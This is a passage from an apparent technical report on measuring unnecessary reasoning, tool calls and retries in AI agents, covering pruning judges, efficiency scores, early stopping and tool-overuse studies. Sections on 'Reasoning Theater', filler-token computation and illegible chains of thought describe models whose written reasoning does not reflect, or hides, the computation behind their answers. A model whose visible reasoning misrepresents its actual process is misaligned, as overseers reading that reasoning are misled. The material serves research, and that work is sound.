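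On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 89.0% of tasks with all its reasoning intact, 89.5% after the judge deleted 41% of the reasoning, and 73.0% with all of it deleted. The 59% that the judge kept was therefore enough to preserve the full 16-point benefit of the reasoning.

On MCP-Atlas, the judge deleted 46% of the reasoning, and success fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deleting all the reasoning lowered success to 56.0%, a drop more than three times as large. With a few hundred tasks, the 2.7-point drop from pruning could easily be chance. But MCP-Atlas was also the more sensitive benchmark in the other two tests, so it would be unwise to assume that pruning is harmless there.

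These results don't show that the 41% can be saved in practice, because the model wrote its full reasoning before the judge deleted parts of it. If the model copies out a policy and then draws the right conclusion from it, the judge can delete the copy, keep the conclusion, and the run will still succeed. But the model may have needed to write the copy to reach the conclusion. The test establishes that the agent can act without the deleted text once the rest exists, not that a model trained or told to skip that text would write the same remainder.

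Pruning this way also saves no output tokens. The customer has already paid for the deleted reasoning, and then pays for the judge and the rewritten reply.

### How much of the output was waste

Zeng and colleagues applied the judge to six models from Moonshot AI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on four benchmarks that also covered customer service. The judge marked roughly 18% of output tokens as waste. The comparison covers only visible replies and tool calls for every model except Kimi K3.

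Detours were the largest pattern for almost every model. The removal tests deleted only strict waste, so detours, the biggest component of the 18%, have never been tested this way. The 18% overstates the available saving because it includes a good deal of exploration that agents could have avoided only in hindsight.

Waste varied much more between benchmarks than between models. It was generally highest on MCP-Atlas, where agents first have to find out which tools and sources they need. Changing how a task presents its tools may therefore reduce the share of waste more than switching models.

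An agent can waste a modest share of its output and still be expensive to use. On more than 45% of tasks, one agent's wasted output alone exceeded everything another agent wrote while solving the same task.

For all six models, failed runs generally had a higher share of waste in their replies and tool calls than successful runs. This fits the suspicion that reviewing only successful runs would miss much of the waste, although Kimi K3's reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Models with less waste were not consistently less successful. The share of waste also did not rise reliably with context length or the number of turns, so a uniform cap on length would cut useful work as well as waste.

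Measuring waste in a different unit can give a very different figure. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had a judge examine 221 runs by two smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need tools such as web search. The judge found 68.0% of tool calls removable. This count includes calls that the agent could have merged with a neighboring one and makes no separate allowance for reasonable exploration. Calls also vary in length, so the share of calls can differ from the share of tokens even within one run. Neither 18% nor 68% is a sensible default for an agent that does other work.

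### Retries that cannot succeed

The main waste the judge misses is the futile retrying that Zeng and colleagues saw when they cut off network access. Many of the attempts seemed reasonable individually, so the judge didn't mark them as removable.

Graders of mathematical reasoning have a similar weakness. Lee and Yu's *Valid Necessary* found that existing evaluators catch logical and factual errors but don't penalize valid steps that contribute nothing. In both cases, the grader accepts a step because it makes sense in context, even if the run didn't need it.

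It would help to use the definition from Ding and colleagues, who count a "failed retry" as redundant when the agent attempts something again without addressing the cause of the failure. By that standard, one agent in their household simulation spent 20.06% of its actions on failed retries. The agent kept a short text summary instead of its full history, and Ding and colleagues argue that such summaries tend to record the agent's actions but not whether or why they failed.

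Reviewers could add this category to the judge's instructions, or have a simple program flag runs that keep returning the same error. Zeng and colleagues recommend handling it in the harness, which can detect the missing resource, tell the model and stop the run.

### How far to trust the judge

*Redundant or Necessary?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more discouraging test of language models as judges. Six experts labeled the steps of 200 successful customer-service runs as redundant or necessary, which took about an hour per run. Language models then labeled the same steps. Their score, F1, combines the share of flagged steps that were redundant with the share of redundant steps that the model found. A judge that found a quarter of the redundant steps, and was right about a quarter of the steps it flagged, would score 25%.

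The best judge scored 24.88%. Judges often flagged steps that later steps depended on, such as a lookup that supplied a necessary fact. Scores varied widely by subject. Given the whole run, GPT-5.4 scored 57.31% on telecom tasks and 8.03% on retail tasks.

This conflicts with the removal tests less than it seems to. Hu and colleagues had their judges assess whole steps, including exploration, told the experts to label uncertain cases as redundant, and inserted artificial redundant steps into the runs. Restated text is easier to recognize because the original is in the context for comparison. And when the pruning test deleted a fact from the reasoning by mistake, the agent could often still find it in a tool result. The judge's marks on repeated text therefore deserve more confidence than its marks on tool calls or detours. For tool calls and detours, a company should have people check a sample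 of its own runs, which takes roughly an hour per run.

### Closed models and live work

Much of the procedure can't be used on models whose reasoning is hidden. Zeng and colleagues could see only summaries of Gemini's reasoning and none of Claude's. Anthropic returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, and customers have to pass it back unchanged when the model uses tools over several turns, so they can't delete one sentence from it and resume the run.

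Kimi K3 kept its earlier reasoning in context in both benchmarks. In an example from OpenAI, the model's reasoning is instead discarded after each step of a conversation, so a removal test would have no old reasoning to delete. The figures of 41% and 46% describe one model in one setup, and there is no good way yet to estimate them for Claude or GPT.

Removal tests are also harder to run on live work than on a benchmark, which scores each result automatically and lets researchers restart a run from the middle. By the time anyone reviews a support agent's record, the customer has left and the database has changed. A company would have to rebuild a sample of its tasks in a test environment before it could delete part of a record and resume the run. Even then, a behavior might occur at a different rate than in live use, as OpenAI found with calculator hacking.

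Showing that a passage can be removed also doesn't show where it came from. An agent that copies out the refund policy before every decision may have picked up the habit in training, or it may be following an instruction in its prompt to cite the policy. The judge marks the same sentences in both cases, and the removal test gives the same result. To tell the two apart, someone has to change the prompt, the harness or the model while holding the rest fixed, and compare the results.

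## Measuring unnecessary reasoning

Customers who can't read a model's reasoning can still see whether each answer was right and how many tokens it took, which is enough to calculate several measures of efficiency. These measures detect excess length, but finding out whether the reasoning affected the answer requires a more intrusive test, usually on a model with open reasoning.

Models can use very different numbers of reasoning tokens on the same problem. In Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a version of DeepSeek's R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens on a competition problem about apple trees, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. Both reached the correct answer. The shorter solution shows that the problem doesn't require 3,000 tokens, but R1 might still fail if limited to 268.

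### Correct answers per thousand tokens

Suppose a model answers the same ten questions at three reasoning settings, with these invented results:

| Setting | Average output tokens | Finished | Right | Changes from the setting above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | |
| Medium | 2,000 | 10 | 8 | 3 wrong to right, 1 right to wrong |
| High | 4,000 | 9 | 8 | 1 wrong to right, 1 right to unfinished |

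Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure efficiency as the number of correct answers per 1,000 output tokens:

efficiency = 1,000 × share of answers right ÷ average output tokens.

This gives 0.6 for Low, 0.4 for Medium and 0.2 for High. The inverse of this measure is the number of tokens per correct answer, which amounts to the cost per successful task with only output counted. The measure ranks Low first even though Low gets two fewer questions right, and a company that loses money on every wrong answer might well prefer Medium.

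An unfinished answer can't be right, so the share of right answers is the share of runs that finish multiplied by the share of finished runs that are right. Any difference in efficiency is therefore exactly the product of three factors. From Medium to High, completion falls from 10 in 10 to 9 in 10 (a factor of 0.9), correctness among finished runs rises from 8 in 10 to 8 in 9 (1.11), and length doubles, which halves efficiency (0.5). The first two factors cancel, so the whole loss comes from length.

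Kaiser and colleagues used this split on a logic benchmark where two older models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had almost the same accuracy, at 76% and 75%. Gemini wrote 14,416 tokens per question and o4-mini wrote 6,232, so Gemini was less than half as efficient. Gemini was usually right when it finished, but it often reached the token limit first. Many of the other inefficient models finished but gave wrong answers, so trimming their reasoning would not have fixed much.

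Raw length also doesn't account for how much work a question requires. Suppose five of the ten questions take 10 steps to solve and the other five take 30. At Medium, the model writes 1,000 tokens on each short question and 3,000 on each long one, or 100 tokens per step on both. At High, it writes 3,000 and 5,000, or 300 tokens per step on the short questions and 167 on the long ones. The excess per step is larger on the short questions, so they are the place to start cutting.

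Few real tasks come with a step count, so Kaiser and colleagues instead use the length of the correct answer from the most efficient model that solved the question. On their four benchmarks, this ranked models by wordiness in nearly the same order as the proper measures of work did. It can't establish the least reasoning a question needs, because a more efficient model could solve it with less.

### The Overthinking Score

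Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, combine accuracy and length into one number. They first turn the average token count *T* into a token efficiency between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest averages among all the models compared:

token efficiency = 1 − (*T* − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest).

The Overthinking Score is the harmonic mean of accuracy *A* and token efficiency *E*, or 2*AE* ÷ (*A* + *E*). Despite the name, a higher score is better. The harmonic mean is low when either value is low, so a model with 90% accuracy and 10% efficiency scores only 0.18.

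The score depends on which other models are in the comparison. The table shows the invented results twice, first for the three settings alone, then with a wordy fourth model that averages 10,000 tokens.

| Setting | Accuracy | Efficiency, three settings | Score | Efficiency, fourth model added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
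| High | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Adding a model that nobody intends to use to the comparison moves Medium ahead of Low and raises High's score from zero to 0.73. Scores from different comparisons therefore can't be compared with each other. The formula also weights accuracy and brevity equally, regardless of what either is worth to a buyer. The score can flag an extreme case, but correct answers per thousand tokens is the better starting point for estimating cost.

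Srivastava and colleagues found extreme cases of unnecessary reasoning. On basic arithmetic, Microsoft's Phi-4 was right 78.9% of the time with 379 tokens per answer, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus was right 69.5% of the time with 6,781. OpenAI's GPT-5 was no more accurate on these tasks at high effort than at low effort. But when they limited reasoning models to 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell from 72% to 44%. A model that has learned to write long answers may need them, even for arithmetic that another model does in far fewer tokens.

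### Marginal benefit and flipped answers

An average over all tokens doesn't show a buyer whether the last thousand were worth paying for. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) raises the reasoning budget in steps of 500 tokens and records the change in accuracy at each step. In the invented data, going from Low to Medium uses 1,000 more tokens and raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, or 10 points per 500 tokens. Going from Medium to High uses another 2,000 tokens and leaves accuracy unchanged.

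That zero is the net result of two changes, as one answer became right and another became wrong. Zhou and colleagues count such flips and divide the harmful ones by the helpful ones. The ratio is 1 to 3 for the first increase and 1 to 1 for the second. A ratio above 1 means that extra reasoning does more harm than good. Flips matter to a buyer even when they cancel out, because they show that the model would answer some questions better with less reasoning and others better with more.

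Flip counts can also be checked, because the number of right answers at the end must equal the number at the start, plus helpful flips, minus harmful ones (6 + 3 − 1 = 8 in the first step). Zhou and colleagues use a sound method, but their published counts fail this check and are not usable. They report 24 helpful and 79 harmful flips on 60 competition problems between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, a net loss of 55 answers, while their accuracy figures for the same range fall by 0.9 points, or about half a problem.

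The researchers also controlled reasoning length artificially. If the model was about to stop before using its budget, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and when the budget ran out they forced it to answer. A buyer who wants to measure the marginal benefit of an effort setting should vary the setting itself.

### Kimi K3 at four levels of effort

Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi K3 on the same tasks from four agent benchmarks with reasoning turned off and at the Low, High and Max settings.

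| Change in setting | Change in output tokens | Success | Added tokens on tasks with the same outcome | Added tokens on failures that became successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off to Low | −1.48 million | Slightly higher | | |
| Low to High | +0.99 million | 69.7% to 78.4% | 69% | 27% |
| High to Max | +0.80 million | No measurable rise | 81% | 12% |

Turning reasoning off produced no real saving. On software repair and retail customer service tasks, the model wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its replies and tool calls as it did at Low. Some of the reasoning seems to have moved into this visible output, where interpretation of tool results took up a much larger share.

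The 81% does not measure waste. Even between Low and High, where the extra reasoning clearly improved success, 69% of the added tokens went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same. That is unavoidable when most tasks would have succeeded or failed at either setting and nobody knows in advance which ones will change. The case against Max is that it did not measurably improve success.

The judge still rated 66% of the reasoning at Max as useful. This doesn't contradict the comparison of settings, which tests whether a run at High would have ended the same way. The judge assesses only whether a passage could be removed from the run it appears in.

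In the date repair, an agent at High might edit the function, run the test and stop. At Max it might also look up every place that calls the function, write a new test for leap years and run that too. The judge would keep most of these steps, since the new test depends on what the agent learned from the callers. Yet if the first edit was correct, the customer pays more for the same working function.

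On tasks that both settings solved, Max cost 1.62 times as much as High, while the share of waste rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%. If High costs 100 units, 23.7 of them are waste. Max then costs 162, of which about 40 are waste. Waste therefore accounts for only about 17 of the 62 added units. The other 45 went to steps that the judge accepted, although the customer would have had the same outcome with High. Deleting all the waste from the Max run would save about 40 units, while switching to High would save 62.

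Kimi K3 used extra effort differently depending on the task. On software repairs, it took more turns, and checking increased more than any other activity. In customer service, the number of turns hardly changed, but the model reasoned longer between the same actions. At higher effort, the reasoning generally contained fewer detours and more restatement.

On most of the benchmarks, the wasted share of the reasoning was highest early in a run and lower toward the end. A hard cap on length would therefore remove the later, more useful part.

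### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A direct way to test reasoning is to cut it short and make the model answer at once. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, do this after every token. At each cut they record the probability *p*ₖ that the model gives to its eventual answer, and compare it with *p*ₜ, the probability after the full reasoning. Their metric, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is the average difference over all the cuts:

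CIR = average over *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence between 25% and 95% is 0.42. Here are three invented cases, simplified to four cuts:

| Case | First quarter | Half | Three quarters | All | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer from the start | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
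| Model settles on it by the halfway point | 25% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.11 |
| Model settles on it at the end | 25% | 25% | 25% | 95% | 0.32 |

In the middle case the score is low, but the model still needs the first half of its reasoning. A low CIR means that the answer was settled for most of the text, but some of the text may still be needed. Anyone using the metric should also look at the individual probabilities.

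Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle with an outcome-only reward. CIR fell on 19 of them, and 18 ended with a score below 0.1. When they trained the same model to answer without reasoning, it did about as well or better on the tasks where its reasoning had ended up with little causal importance. This is stronger evidence of vestigial reasoning than the loan test, which deleted the reasoning of a model that had always written it. But CIR rose reliably on the tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points, so outcome-only reward can also produce reasoning that the model needs.

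Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to newer models in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cutting off the reasoning after each sentence. They kept only cases where the reasoning clearly helped. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped in a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and stayed high. Google's Gemma 4 typically reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The remaining text was full of hedging and rechecking that hardly affected the answer.

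They also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the boundary from the model's internal activity and stop the reasoning there. This cut reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. On benchmarks not used to train the probe, it stopped gpt-oss-20b too early in 3–20% of cases. The method requires access to the model's internals, so only people who run the model themselves can use it.

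The text after the boundary can still affect the answer. When Scalena and colleagues kept this text but altered half of its numbers, 28% of gpt-oss-20b's answers on a set of hard math problems changed, compared with 73% when they altered half of the numbers before the boundary. A corrupted passage can evidently mislead a model even if the model didn't need the original, so a tool that compresses old reasoning and garbles the figures could do more damage than one that deletes the reasoning.

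How early a model settles on an answer also depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the eventual answer from the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often read it near the start, while the written reasoning continued as if the model were still undecided. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged in the internal activity and the written reasoning at closer to the same time. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on the general-knowledge questions and up to 30% on the science questions, at similar accuracy. How much a company could save therefore depends heavily on how many of its requests are easy.

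*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that an answer a probe can decode isn't always final. It may be a leading candidate that the model would still have rejected. Accuracy after early stopping is the better check because it counts the cases in which further reasoning would have corrected the answer.

### Backtracking

Reasoning models often backtrack, writing "Wait" or "Actually" and then trying something else. *Backtracking is Decorative*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, removed the internal signal that triggers backtracking to test whether it helps models catch their mistakes. Backtracking fell by roughly half, and the models were right just as often, across several model families and on both math and other reasoning.

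Boppana and colleagues report results that seem to contradict this. Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the model's belief, and they conclude that such moments reflect real uncertainty. But a model can backtrack because it is uncertain and still not improve its answer. The link between backtracking and belief shifts also holds only at the level of whole responses, and their results were inconsistent on whether the belief shifts at the moment of backtracking.

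The interpretation that backtracking is decorative also has limits. Half of the backtracking remained after the intervention, and that half could include the useful cases. Accuracy could also have stayed the same because the intervention left some errors uncorrected but kept the model from abandoning a similar number of correct answers.

Position may help separate the cases. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the jump in the answer's probability. Before the jump, the word tends to introduce a new line of thought, while after it the model is mostly double-checking or summarizing. A filter that deleted every sentence starting with "Wait" would remove both kinds.

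A single cut-off point won't catch every unnecessary step, however. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) finds that steps that affect the answer are often interleaved with steps that have almost no effect. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that Weiyan Shi and colleagues found that 30–60% of the steps open models wrote on math questions had minimal causal impact. The researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not always apply to the newest commercial models.

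### Useless-looking text that does work

How sensible reasoning looks is not a reliable guide to whether it is useful. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* describes open models, including R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, whose reasoning drifted into random words and mixed languages before they gave a clear answer. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%.

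Part of the evidence behind that paper has since weakened. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment on science questions with a different hosting company. Average illegibility on the paper's scale fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5. Accuracy rose slightly, from 36.6% to 40.5%. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the error rate fell from 78% to 48%. The gibberish probably came from a faulty installation of R1.

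Jozdien, who wrote the paper, accepted this and agreed that the paper doesn't properly support some of its claims. Jozdien still thinks that models got some use out of the illegible text, and the rerun didn't repeat the truncation test. Gibberish may be worse than legible reasoning but still better than stopping. Truncation also removes any readable steps after the cut, which may have caused some of the lost accuracy. The 53% is therefore a poor estimate of what illegible text contributes, but it is a reason to test before deleting that text.

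The evidence from filler text is cleaner, because filler has no content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a tiny model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, with each digit counted modulo 10. The model failed when it had to answer immediately, but reached 100% accuracy when it could first produce a row of dots. Each dot gives the model another position at which to compute, so it can add a different pair of items at each one and then check whether a third item completes the sum.

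The model needed specially designed examples to learn to benefit from filler, and training on ordinary step-by-step reasoning didn't teach it to. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, got no benefit from filler.

Later models can benefit from filler tokens or repeated copies of the problem. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on competition math problems with no reasoning allowed. The model got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 300. Repeating the problem five times also gave 51%. These gains are small compared with that from ordinary reasoning, which raised the score to 90.6%. Filler can also hurt performance. On generated arithmetic, it cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%.

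*Reading Between the Dots* shows that such computation takes place at the filler positions. In DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, the researchers copied the stored intermediate results at these positions from one question into another, and the models' answers changed accordingly. They also recovered the hidden intermediate values with 80–95% accuracy.

A judge that looked only at content would class a row of dots as padding and a repeated problem as restatement. The gain from repetition may help explain why success on MCP-Atlas fell when Zeng and colleagues deleted restatement from the first turn, though Greenblatt put the repeats in the prompt rather than having the model write them. Reviewers therefore can't tell from appearance alone that a passage is wasteful, but they can use appearance to choose which passages to test by removing them.

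## Measuring unnecessary tool calls and repeated actions

A tool call can give a model information that more reasoning can't. Researchers judge whether a call was necessary by asking either what the model could have done without it or what its result added. These two tests can give different answers for the same call.

A call is unnecessary under the first definition if the model could have answered correctly without it, and under the second if its result added no information. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model searches the web before answering Canberra. If it would have answered Canberra anyway, the search was unnecessary under the first definition. But if the model had been uncertain between Canberra and Sydney, the search was still useful under the second, because it resolved that uncertainty.

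The definitions also disagree about the date repair, but in the opposite direction. Researchers usually apply the first definition by removing all the tools, and without tools the model couldn't have repaired a file it had never seen. That test would class reading the file as necessary, without detecting that the second reading returned the same text as the first.

The first definition also needs a threshold, because a model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) calls a question simple if the model gets it right without tools in at least half of eight attempts. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) requires ten correct attempts out of ten. If a model is right 70% of the time without tools, a call would usually count as unnecessary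 under the first threshold and almost always as needed under the second.

### Calls on questions the model can already answer

Zeng, You and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,319 grade-school math questions. They sorted the questions for each model by how accurately it answered them without tools, then gave the model a Python interpreter and let it decide when to run code.

| Model group | Calls per simple question | Accuracy on simple questions, without and with the tool | Calls per complex question | Accuracy on complex questions, without and with the tool |
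|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models (6) | 0.53 | 93.2%, 86.4% | 0.58 | 16.4%, 46.0% |
| Open models trained to use tools (4) | 1.42 | 93.2%, 89.9% | 1.57 | 18.3%, 29.1% |
| Other open models (6) | 0.86 | 95.8%, 81.3% | 0.93 | 14.1%, 15.6% |

The paper's main figure is 0.93 tool calls per simple question, which is roughly the mean of the three groups. Averaging the 16 models directly gives 0.87. By either average, the models used the tool almost as often on questions they could already answer as on questions they usually got wrong.

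Having the tool lowered accuracy on simple questions by 3.29 to 14.48 points, depending on the model group. Most of the 14.48-point loss came from two small Llama models, which dropped 28 and 49 points. The four Qwen models in the same group lost 2.5 points on average.

Zeng, You and colleagues attribute the losses to clutter that needless calls add to the context, but that can't fully explain them. GLM-4.6 made only 0.09 calls per simple question and still lost 5 points. Even if each call fell on a different question, only 9% of the questions would have had a call, and more than half of the answers to those would have had to change from right to wrong.

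Offering a model a tool can make its answers less accurate even if it rarely calls the tool. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, with and without a related tool that couldn't supply the answer. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It could identify an anemometer without the tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast made unnecessary calls in 16% of trials but answered every question correctly. The drop in accuracy after adding a tool is therefore a poor measure of the effect of the calls themselves.

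The baseline in the overuse study also looks unreliable for some models. The study lists 959 of the 1,319 grade-school questions as ones Claude Haiku 4.5 usually failed without tools, compared with 227 for the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B. A problem with answer formatting or scoring seems a more likely explanation than a real difference in arithmetic ability. The large gains on complex questions may partly reflect the same problem.

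In a separate test, none of the available tools was relevant to the request. The leading models still called a tool in about 20% of cases, and open models did so in 37.5%. These calls are unnecessary under both definitions.

### Two causes and two remedies

Zeng, You and colleagues propose that models overuse tools because of outcome-only reward and because they misjudge what they know. For the first cause, they compare the chance of a right answer with and without a call. A model that maximizes its reward should make the call when

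gain in the chance of being right > (λ ÷ *R*) × extra cost of the call,

where *R* is the reward for a right answer and λ is the weight that training puts on cost. Outcome-only reward sets λ to zero, so any gain justifies a call, even one chance in ten thousand. This explains calls that help a little. It doesn't explain calls on questions where the tool lowers accuracy, because outcome-only reward should discourage those. A habit learned on hard problems may be carrying over to easy ones.

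The paper's introduction describes a 65% rise in tool calls during outcome-only training. That figure matches a different comparison in the results, where models trained to use tools averaged 1.42 calls per simple question and other open models averaged 0.86. Nearly all of that gap comes from one model, ReTool-32B, which made 3.09 calls per question. The other three models trained to use tools averaged 0.87.

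The training records are better evidence. After outcome-only training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made 6.8 tool calls per competition math problem, up from 2.2. Some of the added calls were probably useful, since its accuracy on the 2024 problems ended at 40.0%, compared with 10.4% for the original model. Outcome-only reward evidently doesn't always add calls on easy questions. A 32-billion-parameter model made more calls on competition problems after this training, but its calls per grade-school question fell from 1.0 to 0.5.

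To discourage unnecessary calls, Zeng, You and colleagues continued training the model with a small penalty for tool use. A right answer scored 1 point minus 0.05 for each call, and a wrong answer scored −1. A right answer with the maximum of 16 calls still scored 0.2, so the model had no reason to sacrifice accuracy to make fewer calls. But if it was right 90% of the time without a call, making one raised its expected score only if it increased that chance to above about 92%.

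Across the three sets of math questions, average tool calls fell 66.7% for the smaller model, from 5.1 to 1.7, and 60.7% for the larger one, from 2.8 to 1.1. Average accuracy fell by about one point for the smaller model and rose by about one point for the larger. This suggests that most of the earlier calls were avoidable, though the models may also have learned to combine several calculations in one call.

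To study the second cause, the researchers had each model answer every question 1,024 times without tools. When given tools, Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per question even on questions it had answered correctly more than 90% of the time without them. On questions it had almost always got wrong, it often made no call. The researchers conclude that models misjudge the limits of their knowledge.

One remedy is to show a model pairs of its own attempts at the same question, and train it to prefer the one with fewer tool calls. In a study of this method, calls fell by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, the heaviest tool user tested, and its accuracy rose by about 3%. Calls fell by only 22.7% for Qwen3-8B, so 82.8% is not a typical saving.

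Other evidence suggests that models have the information they need and fail to act on it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would fail a task without tools. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time, depending on the model. Cheng and colleagues trained similar probes and traced most wrong decisions to the step between this internal signal and the call. But a probe can extract information that the model never uses, so these results don't settle whether the model misjudges its knowledge in practice.

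The main limit of the overuse study is that all the calls ran Python code for arithmetic or competition mathematics, which a model can often do unaided. The researchers concede that the findings may not carry over to other tools. A support agent can't know a customer's order status without looking it up, so the figure of 0.93 unnecessary calls per easy question shouldn't be used to estimate its bill. The competition sets are also small, at 30 problems each. After the preference training, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on one and gained about 7 on the other.

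Alibaba's Metis, a model that answers questions about images, seems to offer a much larger saving. The abstract of *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall in tool invocations from 98% to 2%, and the introduction applies the same figures to redundant invocations. The baseline is the same model trained without a reward for making fewer calls. The researchers didn't test which calls were redundant, so the figures describe how often the models used tools at all. Metis also ran with instructions to minimize unnecessary tool use. Its accuracy improved, for example from 88.7% to 91.1% on a visual search benchmark, so it evidently managed without most of the calls. This is useful evidence about the training method, but it doesn't show that 98% of an ordinary agent's calls are waste.

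### Needed calls that models skip

Counting only unnecessary calls misses the cases where a model needed a tool and didn't use it. Cheng and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake when they gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic questions and a calculator.

| Model | Questions with an unneeded call | Questions with a needed call | Questions where it skipped a needed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,526 | 438 | 140 |
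| Qwen3-4B | 481 | 253 | 581 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 335 | 419 | 1,204 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 600 | 526 | 1,559 |

If every decision about whether to use the calculator had been correct, Qwen3-8B would have used it on 578 questions instead of 1,964, a 71% decrease. Llama-3.2-3B would have used it on 2,085 instead of 1,126, an 85% increase.

The strict definition raises the figures in the last column because one failure in ten attempts is enough to class a call as needed, and a model that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once. Even so, the same model can make too many calls on one task and too few on another. On a set of factual questions with a search tool, Qwen3-8B skipped needed calls more often than it made unneeded ones.

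Telling a model to use fewer tools can suppress useful calls as well as unnecessary ones. Sun and colleagues built 2,250 test tasks at three levels of difficulty. With neutral instructions, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, nearly two per task. The researchers then told models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly, and divided the change in accuracy by the number of calls saved. A small Qwen model lost about 17 correct answers for every 100 calls saved on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones, so many of its calls on supposedly easy tasks had been useful. Given the same instruction, Llama-3.3-70B made fewer calls with almost no loss of accuracy, even on hard tasks. Because the trade-off varies between models, anyone estimating the waste has to measure it for the model in question.

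### Searching for answers that don't exist

Unlike arithmetic problems, some search questions have no answer to find. If a user asks who won the 2030 World Cup, the model can't answer with or without searching, so it should decline.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions ask about unknown facts, contain a false premise (such as asking how many eggs tigers lay), or leave out essential information. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports this reduction as 12.8%, which is the relative change; the absolute drop is 7 percentage points.

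To include the cost, Xie and colleagues calculate tokens per correct response:

(tokens written + ¼ × tokens read + 500 × searches) ÷ correct responses.

The weights approximate typical prices, and declining when appropriate counts as correct. The average roughly doubled with search, from 382 to 765. Some increase was inevitable because every search adds 500 to the numerator. It is therefore more useful to compare different amounts of searching.

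When allowed up to three searches, OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 60.9% accuracy over the two kinds of question, compared with 57.4% with no searches. When allowed up to 19, it averaged 60.1%, and each correct response cost nearly twice as much as with the limit of three. The absolute costs in this test are several times higher than those for o4-mini elsewhere in the paper, so only the trend is safe to use. In a separate comparison, raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high almost tripled the cost per correct response and left average accuracy at about 60%.

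Xie and colleagues also ran a removal test. They took only questions that a model had answered correctly, removed its searches one at a time starting with the last, and found the smallest number that still produced a correct response. On average, the models made 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, so about two fifths of the searches were unnecessary. As with detours, this is a judgment in hindsight, since a model that has the right answer after one search may still have good reason to check it with a second.

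A search on an unanswerable question can still be useful if it reveals that nobody knows the answer. When every document the models retrieved indicated that the answer was unknown, they nearly always declined to answer. But only 13–22% of the documents they retrieved for such questions indicated this, because people seldom publish pages about what is unknown.

When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a noisier collection of web pages, models kept searching for something better, and the cost per correct response rose to 3.6 times its previous level. An operator could mistake extra searches caused by a poor search index for a trained habit.

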